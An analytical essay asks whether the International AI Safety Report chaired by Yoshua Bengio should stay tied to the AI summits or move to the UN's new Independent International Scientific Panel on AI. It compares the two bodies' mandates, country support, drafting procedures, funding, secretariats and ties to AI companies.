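# Should the International AI Safety Report Stay with the AI Summits or Move to the United Nations?

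## How the Report and its United Nations counterpart came about

The International AI Safety Report reviews the science on general-purpose AI, which includes systems such as large language models that can do many kinds of task. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, the UK government hosts most of its support staff, and its editions have followed the schedule of the international AI summits that began in 2023. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second body for a similar purpose, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). Its members chose Bengio as one of their two co-chairs in March 2026. Whether governments need both, and where the Report belongs if they do, depends first on who asked for each and on what terms.

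Both bodies produce scientific assessments for governments. Experts read the published research on a matter that officials have to decide, judge how strong the evidence is and where specialists disagree, and write up the result for people who cannot do that reading themselves. They run no new experiments and usually give no policy advice, so that governments with opposed politics can at least argue from the same facts. A familiar example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body founded in 1988. It surveys climate science every few years, and governments approve the summaries before publication. Both the UK government, in *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, and Bengio, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, acknowledged the IPCC as an inspiration for the Report. The likeness is limited,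 though, because the IPCC is a standing body with governments as its members, whereas the Report began as a commission for a single document.

Governments had particular reasons for wanting such a document on AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) described the capabilities of the most advanced models as "not fully understood" and therefore hard to predict, and many of the risks as international by nature. The British government later told the UK Parliament that the attendees had agreed that future decisions on AI safety needed appropriate evidence behind them to maintain public trust. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in the Report's second edition. Capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risks arrives slowly, so governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave their societies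 exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

### From one commission to a series

The UK held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, as chair, it issued the Report's founding document, a short statement titled *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). According to the statement, the 29 countries represented and the European Union had "agreed to support the development" of a report on frontier AI, then the most capable general-purpose systems. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and promised him a secretariat, staff who would organise and support the work but, in principle, not decide its findings. An Expert Advisory Panel with representatives of the attending and partner countries would advise him. He was to summarise existing research, make no policy recommendations and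 publish before the next summit.

The commission therefore covered one report with one deadline. The work also had ties to the United Nations from the start. The UK expected the analysis to inform the UN's advisory body on AI, and Bengio already sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board.

The next summit met in Seoul little more than six months later, and Bengio's team finished an interim report for it in May 2024. Bengio counted over 70 contributing experts, including 32 nominated by the participating countries. The full first edition followed on 29 January 2025, in time for the Paris summit that February. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the number of experts had by then reached 100, and the advisory panel had members from 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

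With that edition, Bengio completed the work the UK had commissioned at Bletchley about fifteen months earlier, but the Report continued. The UK government moved it from its own website to a dedicated one and promised "future reports" there. In the autumn of 2025 the team added two Key Updates, short reports between full editions. The first came out in October, and the second, on technical safeguards and risk management, came out on 25 November, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025). Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that the team added the updates because the field was moving too fast for one report a year to keep up.

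The second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the Delhi summit. It does not list the United States among the governments with nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel, although the United States had nominated an expert for the first edition. Bengio had narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly so that the Report would complement the new UN Panel.

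### What the summits agreed about the Report

An interim or full edition of the Report has been available for discussion at each summit after Bletchley. The declarations that governments adopted at these summits cover the Report much more briefly than one might expect.

The Bletchley Declaration does not mention the Report, which appears only in the UK's statement as chair. In the Declaration, the participating countries aimed to build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks and to sustain it as capabilities grew. Bengio has written of "a resolution taken by 30 countries", and the UK government described the first edition as "mandated by more than 30 countries". Both descriptions go further than the founding statement, in which the attending governments agreed to support the work and the UK commissioned it. Bengio's office, the Office of the Chair of the International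 AI Safety Report, has tended to name only the UK government as the commissioner. It did so in *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, in *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, and, for the second edition, in PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

Official support was strongest at the Seoul summit. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, reproduces all three texts from that meeting. In an annex to their declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed their intention to promote common scientific understandings "through assessments such as the International AI Safety Report". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union noted the interim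 report, looked forward to the final one, and resolved "to work together to advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk". The ministers' statement comes closer than any other summit declaration to authorising later editions, but it does not specify that the future reports would be editions of this Report, and it sets no dates and names no chair. Brazil, China and Ireland, which had all attended the Bletchley summit, are not among the 27 countries.

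The leaders' statement from the Paris summit, held less than two weeks after the Report's first edition came out, no longer mentioned the Report. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their role in cooperation on AI safety, but the scientific body they endorsed was the UN Panel. They reaffirmed their commitment to start the Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to all member states, and to align existing efforts while "avoiding duplication". They did not say which efforts might overlap, and it would be a stretch to read the phrase as a judgment on the Report. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign (Business Standard, 2025), so the UK, which hosts the Report, is not a signatory to the only declaration from the four summits that endorses the UN Panel.

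The Delhi declaration of February 2026, in the version from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is supported by 90 countries and does not mention the Report, the UN Panel or the word "safety". A separate set of "frontier AI commitments" from Delhi did not explicitly mention earlier summits' attempts at coordination, according to TIME. India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had nonetheless written a foreword to the Report's second edition, and Bengio had told Transformer that he valued such summits for the informal coordination they made possible.

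No summit declaration has renewed the mandate, so it still rests on the 2023 Bletchley summit. In their forewords to the second edition, Bengio and Vaishnaw both write that it "builds on the mandate" of that summit, whereas the UK government had written that the first edition "delivers on that mandate". The countries at Bletchley wanted to sustain their understanding as capabilities increased, which no single report could do. That purpose can fairly be read as supporting a series, but it does not amount to a second commission. In practice, the series has continued because the UK was willing to staff it and other governments were willing to nominate experts.

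### The UK as temporary host

On the day the first edition came out, the UK government said in the notes to its press release that it would provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", and that Bengio would continue as chair for 2025. The participating countries had agreed to this, according to the UK government's notice for the edition. The UK said the choice of a home would draw on discussions within the Global Digital Compact (a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation), the Network of AI Safety Institutes (which links government institutes working on AI safety) and "other forums", and on consultations with stakeholders. In the same release, Clara Chappaz, then the French minister for AI, called for the work to continue "in the long term in the general interest".

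This wording sets no deadline and does not specify who has to agree. The UK did not promise to hand the Report to the UN, since the list includes a network of national institutes as well as the Compact. Nor did it reserve the Report for the summits, which are not on the list unless they count among the "other forums". But by looking for an international home for the Report, the UK conceded that the British one was provisional.

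The arrangement has since become somewhat less British. Bengio and colleagues list nine secretariat staff at the UK AI Security Institute, the government's research body on risks from advanced AI, and five at Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded. The Crown owns the copyright in the second edition, which is available under an open licence.

### The United Nations sets up its own panel

The UN reached its panel by a slower and more formal route. In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres convened a temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI, whose work the UK had wanted Bengio's analysis to inform. Its final report in 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. Member states called for both in the Global Digital Compact that September. The General Assembly created them by consensus on 26 August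 2025 with resolution 79/325.

The Assembly's purposes were wider than Bletchley's. It wanted 40 experts to assess AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks, and it tied the Global Dialogue to sustainable development and closing digital divides, according to the United Nations' press summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, called these countries' full inclusion in shaping AI governance "key".

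The UN Panel's work recurs by design. The panel must submit a report to the Global Dialogue every year. It may also issue thematic briefs, which are short papers on single subjects, whenever its members think them necessary, and it may update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its remit excludes military uses of AI. No summit has given the Report such a standing mandate, or a forum that is required to receive it.

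The UN held an open call for members from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Guterres recommended 40 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, the same month the Report's second edition came out. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

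Bengio thus took on a leading role in the UN Panel one month after publishing the second edition of the Report as its chair. The UN's short biography of him mentions his university post, his two research organisations and his Turing Award, but not the Report. The UN also calls its panel "the first global scientific body" on AI and contrasts it with unnamed "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". The claim to be first is defensible if the Report counts as a publication and not a body. As a description of the Report, "one-off" has been inaccurate since the second edition.

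The UN Panel released a Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, as Mila recounts, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes that meeting as the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies, academics and civil society. The panel's next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

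### The Report since February 2026

The Report has no such published timetable. As of early December 2026, no announcement had come to light about a third edition, its chair and staff, or the Report's permanent home. The UK promised to provide the secretariat until there was agreement on a home, and there is no sign of an agreement. Bengio's position is less clear. The UK's undertaking covered his chairmanship for 2025, and he was still chair when the second edition appeared, but no later statement extending or ending his term has come to light.

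The lack of an announcement does not show that the series has stopped. Bengio and colleagues write that the second edition was planned between February and July 2025, directly after the first, so a third edition on the same timetable would be well advanced by now. It could be presented at the next summit, which is due in Geneva in 2027, according to Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*.

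## Which countries stand behind each body

When comparing the Report with the UN Panel, "legitimacy" can mean either the number and variety of states behind a body or its acceptance by the states that host the leading AI developers, chiefly the United States and China. According to Brookings, the UN Panel's preliminary report put the US share of computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and China's at roughly 15%. A body could have the support of almost every other government and still lack the two with the most direct control over developers. The UN Panel has broader support than the Report, though its advantage is smaller than its supporters suggest. The US government backs neither body, and moving the Report would probably not change that.

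### Counting the countries

Governments nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, who give Bengio technical feedback on the Report, so each country on that panel has a government that nominated an adviser. Members of the UN Panel serve in a personal capacity, so their nationalities show only where they come from.

| | Expert Advisory Panel, second edition | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 29 | 37 |
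| African countries | 3 | 8 |
| Countries in the G77 and China | 12 | 18 |
| United States | no nominee | 2 members |
| China | 1 nominee | 2 members |
| Russia | no nominee | 1 member |

The figures for the Report come from the contributors' pages of Bengio and colleagues' second edition, which also list nominees of the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The three African countries are Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The 12 countries from the G77 and China, a bloc of 134 nations, are those three plus Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

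The figures for the UN Panel come from the United Nations' official list, *Panel Members*, which has 37 nationalities. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* also lists 37. Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, said 33 countries when she briefed the General Assembly in June 2026, according to an automatic, unofficial transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most the UN allows for any nationality. The United Nations considered geographical balance and the inclusion of candidates from developing countries when choosing among the more than 2,600 applicants.

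The difference is largest for Africa, which accounts for about a tenth of the countries on the Expert Advisory Panel and over a fifth of those on the UN Panel. For the G77 and China as a whole, the share rises only from about two fifths to about half. Some developing countries would not gain from a move. Nine of the 29 countries with a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel have no national on the UN Panel, including Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia.

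The two bodies differ more in who can join than in how many countries they include. Candidates from any country could apply to the UN Panel. The Report's Expert Advisory Panel consists of nominees from the 30 nations that the UK invited to Bletchley and from the three international organisations, according to a UK government notice, *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members* (2025). Twenty-nine of those countries, all except the United States, backed the second edition. No new country has joined, although 90 countries supported the declaration of the Delhi summit. This weakens the Report's claim to a worldwide audience, but the UK could fix it without a move to the UN by inviting more governments to nominate advisers. The Report's founding statement already allowed for "partner countries" beyond those at the summit.

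### The vote on the UN Panel's members

The General Assembly had created the UN Panel by consensus, but it split over the appointment of the members. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's 40 candidates, and the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members recorded no vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to the Associated Press.

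The United States objected to the UN's involvement as such. The US delegate called the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. AP also quotes her as saying that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the members had not been selected transparently. These objections did not concern the quality of the 40 experts, two of whom are American professors.

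Ukraine abstained for a much narrower reason. Its delegate supported the UN Panel but had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, the member from Russia, because of his links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The United Nations itself describes Neznamov as a managing director at Sberbank. Ukraine also joined the European Union's statement welcoming the UN Panel, so its abstention should not count as opposition to it.

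Countries were more divided in late November 2026, when the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The vote was 79 to 57, after objections from the United States and the European Union. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, which the full Assembly was to take up in December.

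The European Union had welcomed the UN Panel in February, so its objection probably had more to do with this text or its sponsor than with the Panel. Still, a UN body can be named in resolutions that divide its supporters, and the Report would run the same risk inside the UN.

### Would a different home change the American position?

In July 2025, the UK government's notice still listed a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce as the American nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel. In February 2026, Bengio confirmed to TIME that the United States had commented on earlier versions of the second edition but declined to back the final one. The department did not answer TIME's request for comment. Nobody outside the US government seems to know whether it disliked the content or was simply withdrawing from another international project, as it had from the Paris climate agreement and the World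 Health Organization.

The lack of American backing has weakened the Report less than might be expected. The second edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, so American backing would not have implied agreement with the findings. Researchers at American universities are among its writers, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed it. China's government, by contrast, nominated an adviser, but none of the leading Chinese developers is among the industry reviewers.

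The Report may also have reached legislators in both countries. Participants in a July 2026 discussion at Brookings said that the incident-reporting provisions of SB 53, a Californian law, draw on the Report, and that its division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks appears in Chinese AI law. Brookings does not name the speakers or the Chinese provisions, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

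The summit series did not keep the United States on board, and the UN might not bring it back. The United States withdrew its support even though the second edition was ready in time for a summit and an American nominee had been in place. It had already refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance claimed that regulation could "kill a transformative industry", as Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* reports. That complaint applies to international AI governance in any setting, including the UN.

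The part about the UN is a prediction, but the evidence for it is good. The US opposes the UN Panel on the grounds that the UN lacks competence over AI, so moving the Report there would give Washington a further reason to stay away. Two facts weigh slightly against this prediction. The US delegate objected to the UN Panel "as currently constituted", which leaves some room for a different arrangement. A White House adviser also spoke at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, where, in Brookings' summary, she discussed adoption, economic growth and "liberty-preserving deployment". However, an adviser's attendance falls well short of US acceptance of a UN role in AI.

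A later US administration could return to the Report more easily than it could endorse the UN Panel. To return to the Report, it would need only to nominate one adviser, without a vote or a change of doctrine. To endorse the UN Panel, it would have to abandon a position that the United States has argued before the whole Assembly. The US delegate did promise support for "like-minded nations working together" on AI, which sounds closer to a summit than to the UN, but the Report hardly fits that description because China has a nominee on its Expert Advisory Panel.

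China takes part in both bodies and would presumably stay with the Report in either home. It also has the option of working through the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative. According to Brookings, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed the agreement to establish that organization in July 2026. Russia takes part only in the UN Panel, so a move to the UN would broaden the group of countries involved in the Report but would not add a country that is home to leading AI developers. The move would also leave Ukraine, which nominates an adviser to the Report, with no national on the body that took it over.

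### What governments have asked for

The June 2026 briefing is the fullest public record of governments' views of the UN Panel. Thirty-five delegations spoke, some for groups of states, but the United States did not. Only the United Kingdom mentioned the Report. Its delegate asked how the UN Panel would separate its work from existing work, and gave the Report as an example of technical safety reporting that the Panel should not repeat. Ressa replied at the end of the meeting that the Report had been an important source for the UN Panel, which cited it in its preliminary report.

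No government asked for the Report to join the UN or to stay out of it. The other statements concern the UN's role in AI or the work of the UN Panel, and apply to the Report only by inference.

Brazil comes closest to arguing that the Report should move to the UN. Its delegate called the UN "the most legitimate, inclusive, and appropriate forum for global discussions" on AI and warned against institutional fragmentation. China's delegate wanted the UN to play "a leading role" in AI governance. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the G77 and China, asked that the UN Panel align with existing UN initiatives and avoid duplication, but that request concerned coherence within the UN. Brazil and China both have nominees on the Report's Expert Advisory Panel, and evidently do not see their support for the UN as a reason to withdraw them.

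India hosted the latest summit, and its minister wrote a foreword to the Report's second edition. India's delegate told the Assembly that risks "should not become the sole focus" of the UN Panel, which should give "equal attention" to ways for developing countries to benefit from AI. The delegate also insisted on strict adherence to the agreed mandate and presented the Panel as contributing to the vision of the Delhi summit. India thus treats the UN and the summit series as compatible. But the Report does not try to give opportunities equal attention, because Bengio narrowed the second edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

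The European Union wants international cooperation on AI "with the UN at its core", and at the briefing it asked how the UN Panel would work with other AI initiatives. It suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, including cybersecurity and malicious use by non-state actors, which the Report also covers. France's delegate expected the UN Panel's report to help prepare for the next AI summit, in Geneva. If that happens, governments at the summits will have a scientific assessment to discuss even if there isn't another edition of the Report.

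The United Kingdom has supported the UN Panel but has not offered to merge the Report into it. In February its delegate urged the Panel's new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. In June he encouraged them to concentrate on "core scientific questions" and on wider access to scientific expertise and methods for evaluating AI. These requests suggest that the UK expects both bodies to exist and wants them to have clearly separate roles.

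### Seats and influence

Advocates of the UN often argue that it is more inclusive. Iran's delegate said in February that "the voice of developing countries must be heard", and Morocco's warned in June that closed circles would otherwise decide the rules for AI. On this view, the International AI Safety Report is a poor basis for worldwide decisions because most of the 29 governments that advise on it are outside Africa, Latin America and South Asia. An obvious objection is that a seat in either body does not guarantee influence.

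This applies especially to the Report. Developing countries have a fair share of the nominees, but those nominees only comment on drafts. Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers, including the two lead writers, and nearly all of them work for institutions in North America or Europe. The clearest exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing. None of the 33 gives an affiliation in Africa, Latin America or India. Four of the 24 senior advisers work at institutions in Brazil, Chile or China. The outside reviewers are somewhat more varied and include the African Centre for Technology Studies, the Indian industry association NASSCOM and the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda.

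The UN Panel does better, though fewer of its members work in developing countries than their nationalities suggest. Nineteen of its 40 members are nationals of countries in the G77 and China. Going by published biographies, 11 of them work at least partly in such countries. Six, from Burkina Faso, Egypt, Iran, Nigeria, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal, have posts at European or North American universities. The biographies don't make clear where the other two work. Only three of the eight African members clearly work in Africa, one of them as head of a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Researchers with posts abroad can still keep ties to home. For example, Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso.

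Even so, the inclusion argument partly holds. The share on the UN Panel, 11 of 40, is much larger than on the Report's writing team, and the Panel's members draft its reports themselves. A researcher in Kampala or Chennai would therefore have more influence over the text as a member of the UN Panel than as a nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel.

Governments gain less from the UN Panel. In June the G77 and China, a bloc of 134 states, asked what "concrete recommendation" the Panel was considering on access to technology, and raised financing and technology transfer too. China and the Philippines also asked for recommendations. Bengio answered that the Panel makes no recommendations because they would quickly politicise it. The Panel's scientific independence depends on being able to refuse such requests.

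The bloc can affect the choice of subjects. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting of the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings. If the Report moved to the UN, it would probably face steady pressure to widen its scope, though it could still cover safety. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that the UN Panel's preliminary report had gone beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Several saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion there abstract.

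Both bodies review existing research, which also limits how inclusive they can be, whichever members they choose. Indonesia's delegate pointed out that research evidence from developing countries remains scarce, and Uganda's delegate added that such countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems. Until more research comes from developing countries, an assessment by experts from every region will still rest largely on studies from a few rich countries and China.

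## Who writes each report and who can influence it

Governments nominate advisers to the Report and appoint the members of the UN Panel, but they do not approve the text of either report. Bengio makes the final decisions on the Report's content, while the 40 members of the UN Panel decide theirs collectively. Anyone who wanted to skew the findings would have to do so less directly, through staff, funding, appointments or the power to end the work.

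### The chair's authority over the Report

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the Report. As chair, Bengio decides the scope, appoints the writers and senior advisers, and has the final say on content and wording. The Expert Advisory Panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. If its members cannot agree, the chair decides. Members who still object, including any nominated by governments, can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix but cannot remove text.

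These arrangements formally cover only the first edition and its interim version. The UK intended to review them before further reports, but the only change logged after February 2024 on its notice, *International AI Safety Report*, is a new list of advisers.

The second edition nevertheless went through much the same process. Bengio and colleagues say that outside specialists read early drafts, and that a consolidated draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies. The writers took up comments "where appropriate". The review was a little less external than it looks, because five of the civil society organisations each employ one of the writers: the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI.

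The UK AI Security Institute and Mila share the secretariat. Under the 2024 rules, its staff advise Bengio on whom to recruit as writers and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. They also collate the Expert Advisory Panel's comments and coordinate the edits that follow.

### How the UN Panel drafts and signs off

The Secretary-General draws up the list of the panel's members, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) bar UN employees and allow no more than two members from the same employer. Governments can nominate candidates, and one did nominate the Russian member to whom Ukraine objected, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised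 not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

Bengio explained the drafting to the General Assembly in June 2026, as UN Transcripts records. The members divided into seven working groups:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
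- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, capacity-building and reliability

Members ranked the working groups they wanted to join, and they could read the drafts and attend the meetings of all the other groups. A volunteer facilitator kept each group on schedule but had no more say than the other members. At a meeting in Madrid in April, the members formed an editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text.

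In Madrid they also considered what would happen if one member disagreed strongly enough to hold up the whole report. They decided that each member would read the complete final text and give it a "go" or "no-go". The report would state any member's disagreement, but no member could veto the majority's view. In the end, all 40 members approved the report.

The United Nations states that the UN Panel's findings are not subject to its review or approval and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. But UN staff did help with the writing. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) credits three people from the United Nations University with "editing and drafting support". They answer to the Panel on content and to the university on administration. The report also names nine rapporteurs from UN agencies and departments,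 but it does not explain their duties or state that they too answer to the Panel on content.

The UN Panel finished this text in about three months, apparently without an outside review like the Report's. Bengio told the Assembly that a mechanism for consulting other experts might follow. For now, outsiders check the Report more thoroughly, while the UN Panel has a stronger safeguard against relying on one person's judgment.

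### Why governments do not approve either text

The IPCC gives governments a much larger role. They help define the report's questions and comment on drafts, while experts assess the evidence and write the report. Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present, until they agree on the wording. Because governments have accepted every sentence, they cannot easily dispute the science in later negotiations.

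The IPCC's process is slow and sacrifices some independence. Tony Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, writes that an IPCC assessment takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Oweke is a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and previously negotiated on AI at the UN for the G77 and China. Politics doesn't account for all of that time, as Oweke also credits the long cycle with allowing extensive scientific review. But an assessment of AI on that schedule would be out of date long before it appeared. On independence, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), call the approved summary the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem" in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*.

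The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a middle option, in which an Advisory Council could amend the UN report and would approve the final version. Each amendment would need a two-thirds majority. The aim was to encourage political buy-in without giving any single objector a veto. The Assembly did not adopt the idea.

Bengio defended the stricter separation at a press briefing in July 2026, according to a UN transcript. He argued that truth and preferences are different things and that mixing them distorts the truth, and gave the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary as an example. An AFP reporter objected that the IPCC had also focused on explaining the science 30 years ago, that this had not worked, and that many of its experts had since begun telling governments what to do. The reporter asked whether being unable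 to make recommendations limited the UN Panel. Bengio answered that the Global Dialogue exists to discuss policy, and that scientists remain free to argue for policies outside the UN Panel.

His answer conflates two safeguards. The UN Panel makes no recommendations, and governments have no vote on its text. The first may prevent some disputes, but the second is the Panel's main protection. The IPCC also avoids prescribing policy, yet governments still fight over its summary. Governments have no vote on the Report's text either. The United States declined to back the second edition but could not delay its publication. Under the IPCC's procedure, it could have refused to agree to the summary. However, no government has committed itself to the findings of the Panel or the Report, so any government can ignore them with few consequences.

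This arrangement came out of a disagreement between governments over how much influence they should have. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the UN Panel administrative and governance guidance, and a bigger role in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague resolution that left the rules of procedure open. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* supports this account, since it describes the June 2025 draft as less detailed than earlier versions. Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, but he is open about their wish for a link to governments.

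The members therefore had to invent their procedures while they wrote. The sign-off is one of these procedures. It is sensible, but they could presumably change it as easily as they made it. In June the UK asked whether they would publish their methodology. In July Tucker and colleagues complained that the preliminary report did not explain how members reach a conclusion when they disagree.

### Secretariats and money

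Oweke also writes that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to hold the secretariat. He explains that UN agencies compete for mandates and donors, and that governments preferred to draw on all the agencies that work on AI. The United Nations, however, states that the office coordinates the secretariat, under its head, Amandeep Singh Gill. Both statements can be true, because in the resolution governments asked the Secretary-General to use "United Nations system-wide capacities" and neither named nor excluded the office. The secretariat does include people from other agencies, as Oweke says governments wanted, but the staff responsible for coordination, fundraising and communications all come from Gill's office.

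The resolution provides no new budget for the UN Panel. The Secretary-General must support it from existing resources, and the resolution invites voluntary contributions, which must be public. The preliminary report names the donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund that grew out of the eBay founder's fortune, but it gives no amounts or conditions, as Tucker and colleagues point out. At the June briefing, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings. None of this shows that a donor influenced the text, but the panel is not wholly independent of governments if it has to ask them for travel money.

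The Report's finances are even less visible. The UK pays for its share of the secretariat, but no budget for the Report appears to be public.

### Ties to AI companies

Governments on both sides of the negotiations agreed that the UN Panel had to be independent of the technology industry. Oweke doubts that it can be, because four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. He does not name them, but based on the United Nations' list of members, they are probably Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Silvio Savarese of Salesforce and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft.

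The European Union asked in June how the UN Panel handled such conflicts and kept members' employers out of its deliberations. Ressa said that members disclose their interests continually and raise concerns about undue influence with one another. Ressa also said that confidentiality arrangements apply and that there are strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents.

Outsiders cannot check any of this, because the preliminary report contains no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues compare it with the European Medicines Agency, which publishes such declarations in a searchable database, and with the IPCC, which keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them. They stress that they have found no evidence of capture. One of them, Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so their criticism is unlikely to come from hostility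 to it.

In September, the British newspaper Byline Times reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after an investigation into the panel's links with donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*). These links do not show that anyone changed a finding, but they make it harder to rely on disclosures that the public cannot see.

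The Report keeps companies further from the writing than the UN Panel does. None of its 33 writers lists a leading AI developer as an employer, and companies such as OpenAI and Meta only comment on the draft. A Meta employee sits on the UN Panel and helps decide what its text says, though as one of 40 members. The Report is no better than the Panel on disclosure. The Report's rules call for transparency about contributors' interests, but the contributors' pages of the second edition give only affiliations.

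Companies also influence both bodies through the evidence they supply. Tucker and colleagues criticise the UN Panel for warning about developers' assessments of their own systems while relying on figures from developers. The Report also uses such material, such as companies' own analyses of cyberattacks. Better membership rules would not solve this problem, because developers know things about their systems that nobody else can measure.

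### Does having one host compromise the Report?

The UK chose the chair and employs most of the secretariat, and the series depends on the UK's promise to provide staff until there is agreement on a permanent home. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), has a UK government department's report number. A critic could add that the UK's AI Security Institute publishes research in the field the Report reviews. Bengio also narrowed the second edition's scope, which brought it closer to the Institute's interests, although he attributes the change to extensive consultation.

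Crown copyright is a weak part of this case, because owning the copyright gives neither the UK nor the United Nations control over the wording. The UK also releases the Report under an open licence, whereas the United Nations holds the copyright in the UN Panel's preliminary report and restricts commercial reproduction.

There is no evidence that the UK has altered a finding. The rules give it no right of approval, and some of the secretariat's staff do not work for it. A more realistic worry is that the secretariat could steer the text in small ways, through its advice on writers or its handling of governments' comments, without readers knowing. The rules make the openness of the process "subject to any government confidentiality", which can make such influence harder to detect. The UK could answer much of this criticism by publishing current procedures and the comments it receives. Adding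 a second host government would further reduce the Report's dependence on the UK, and neither step requires a move to the UN.

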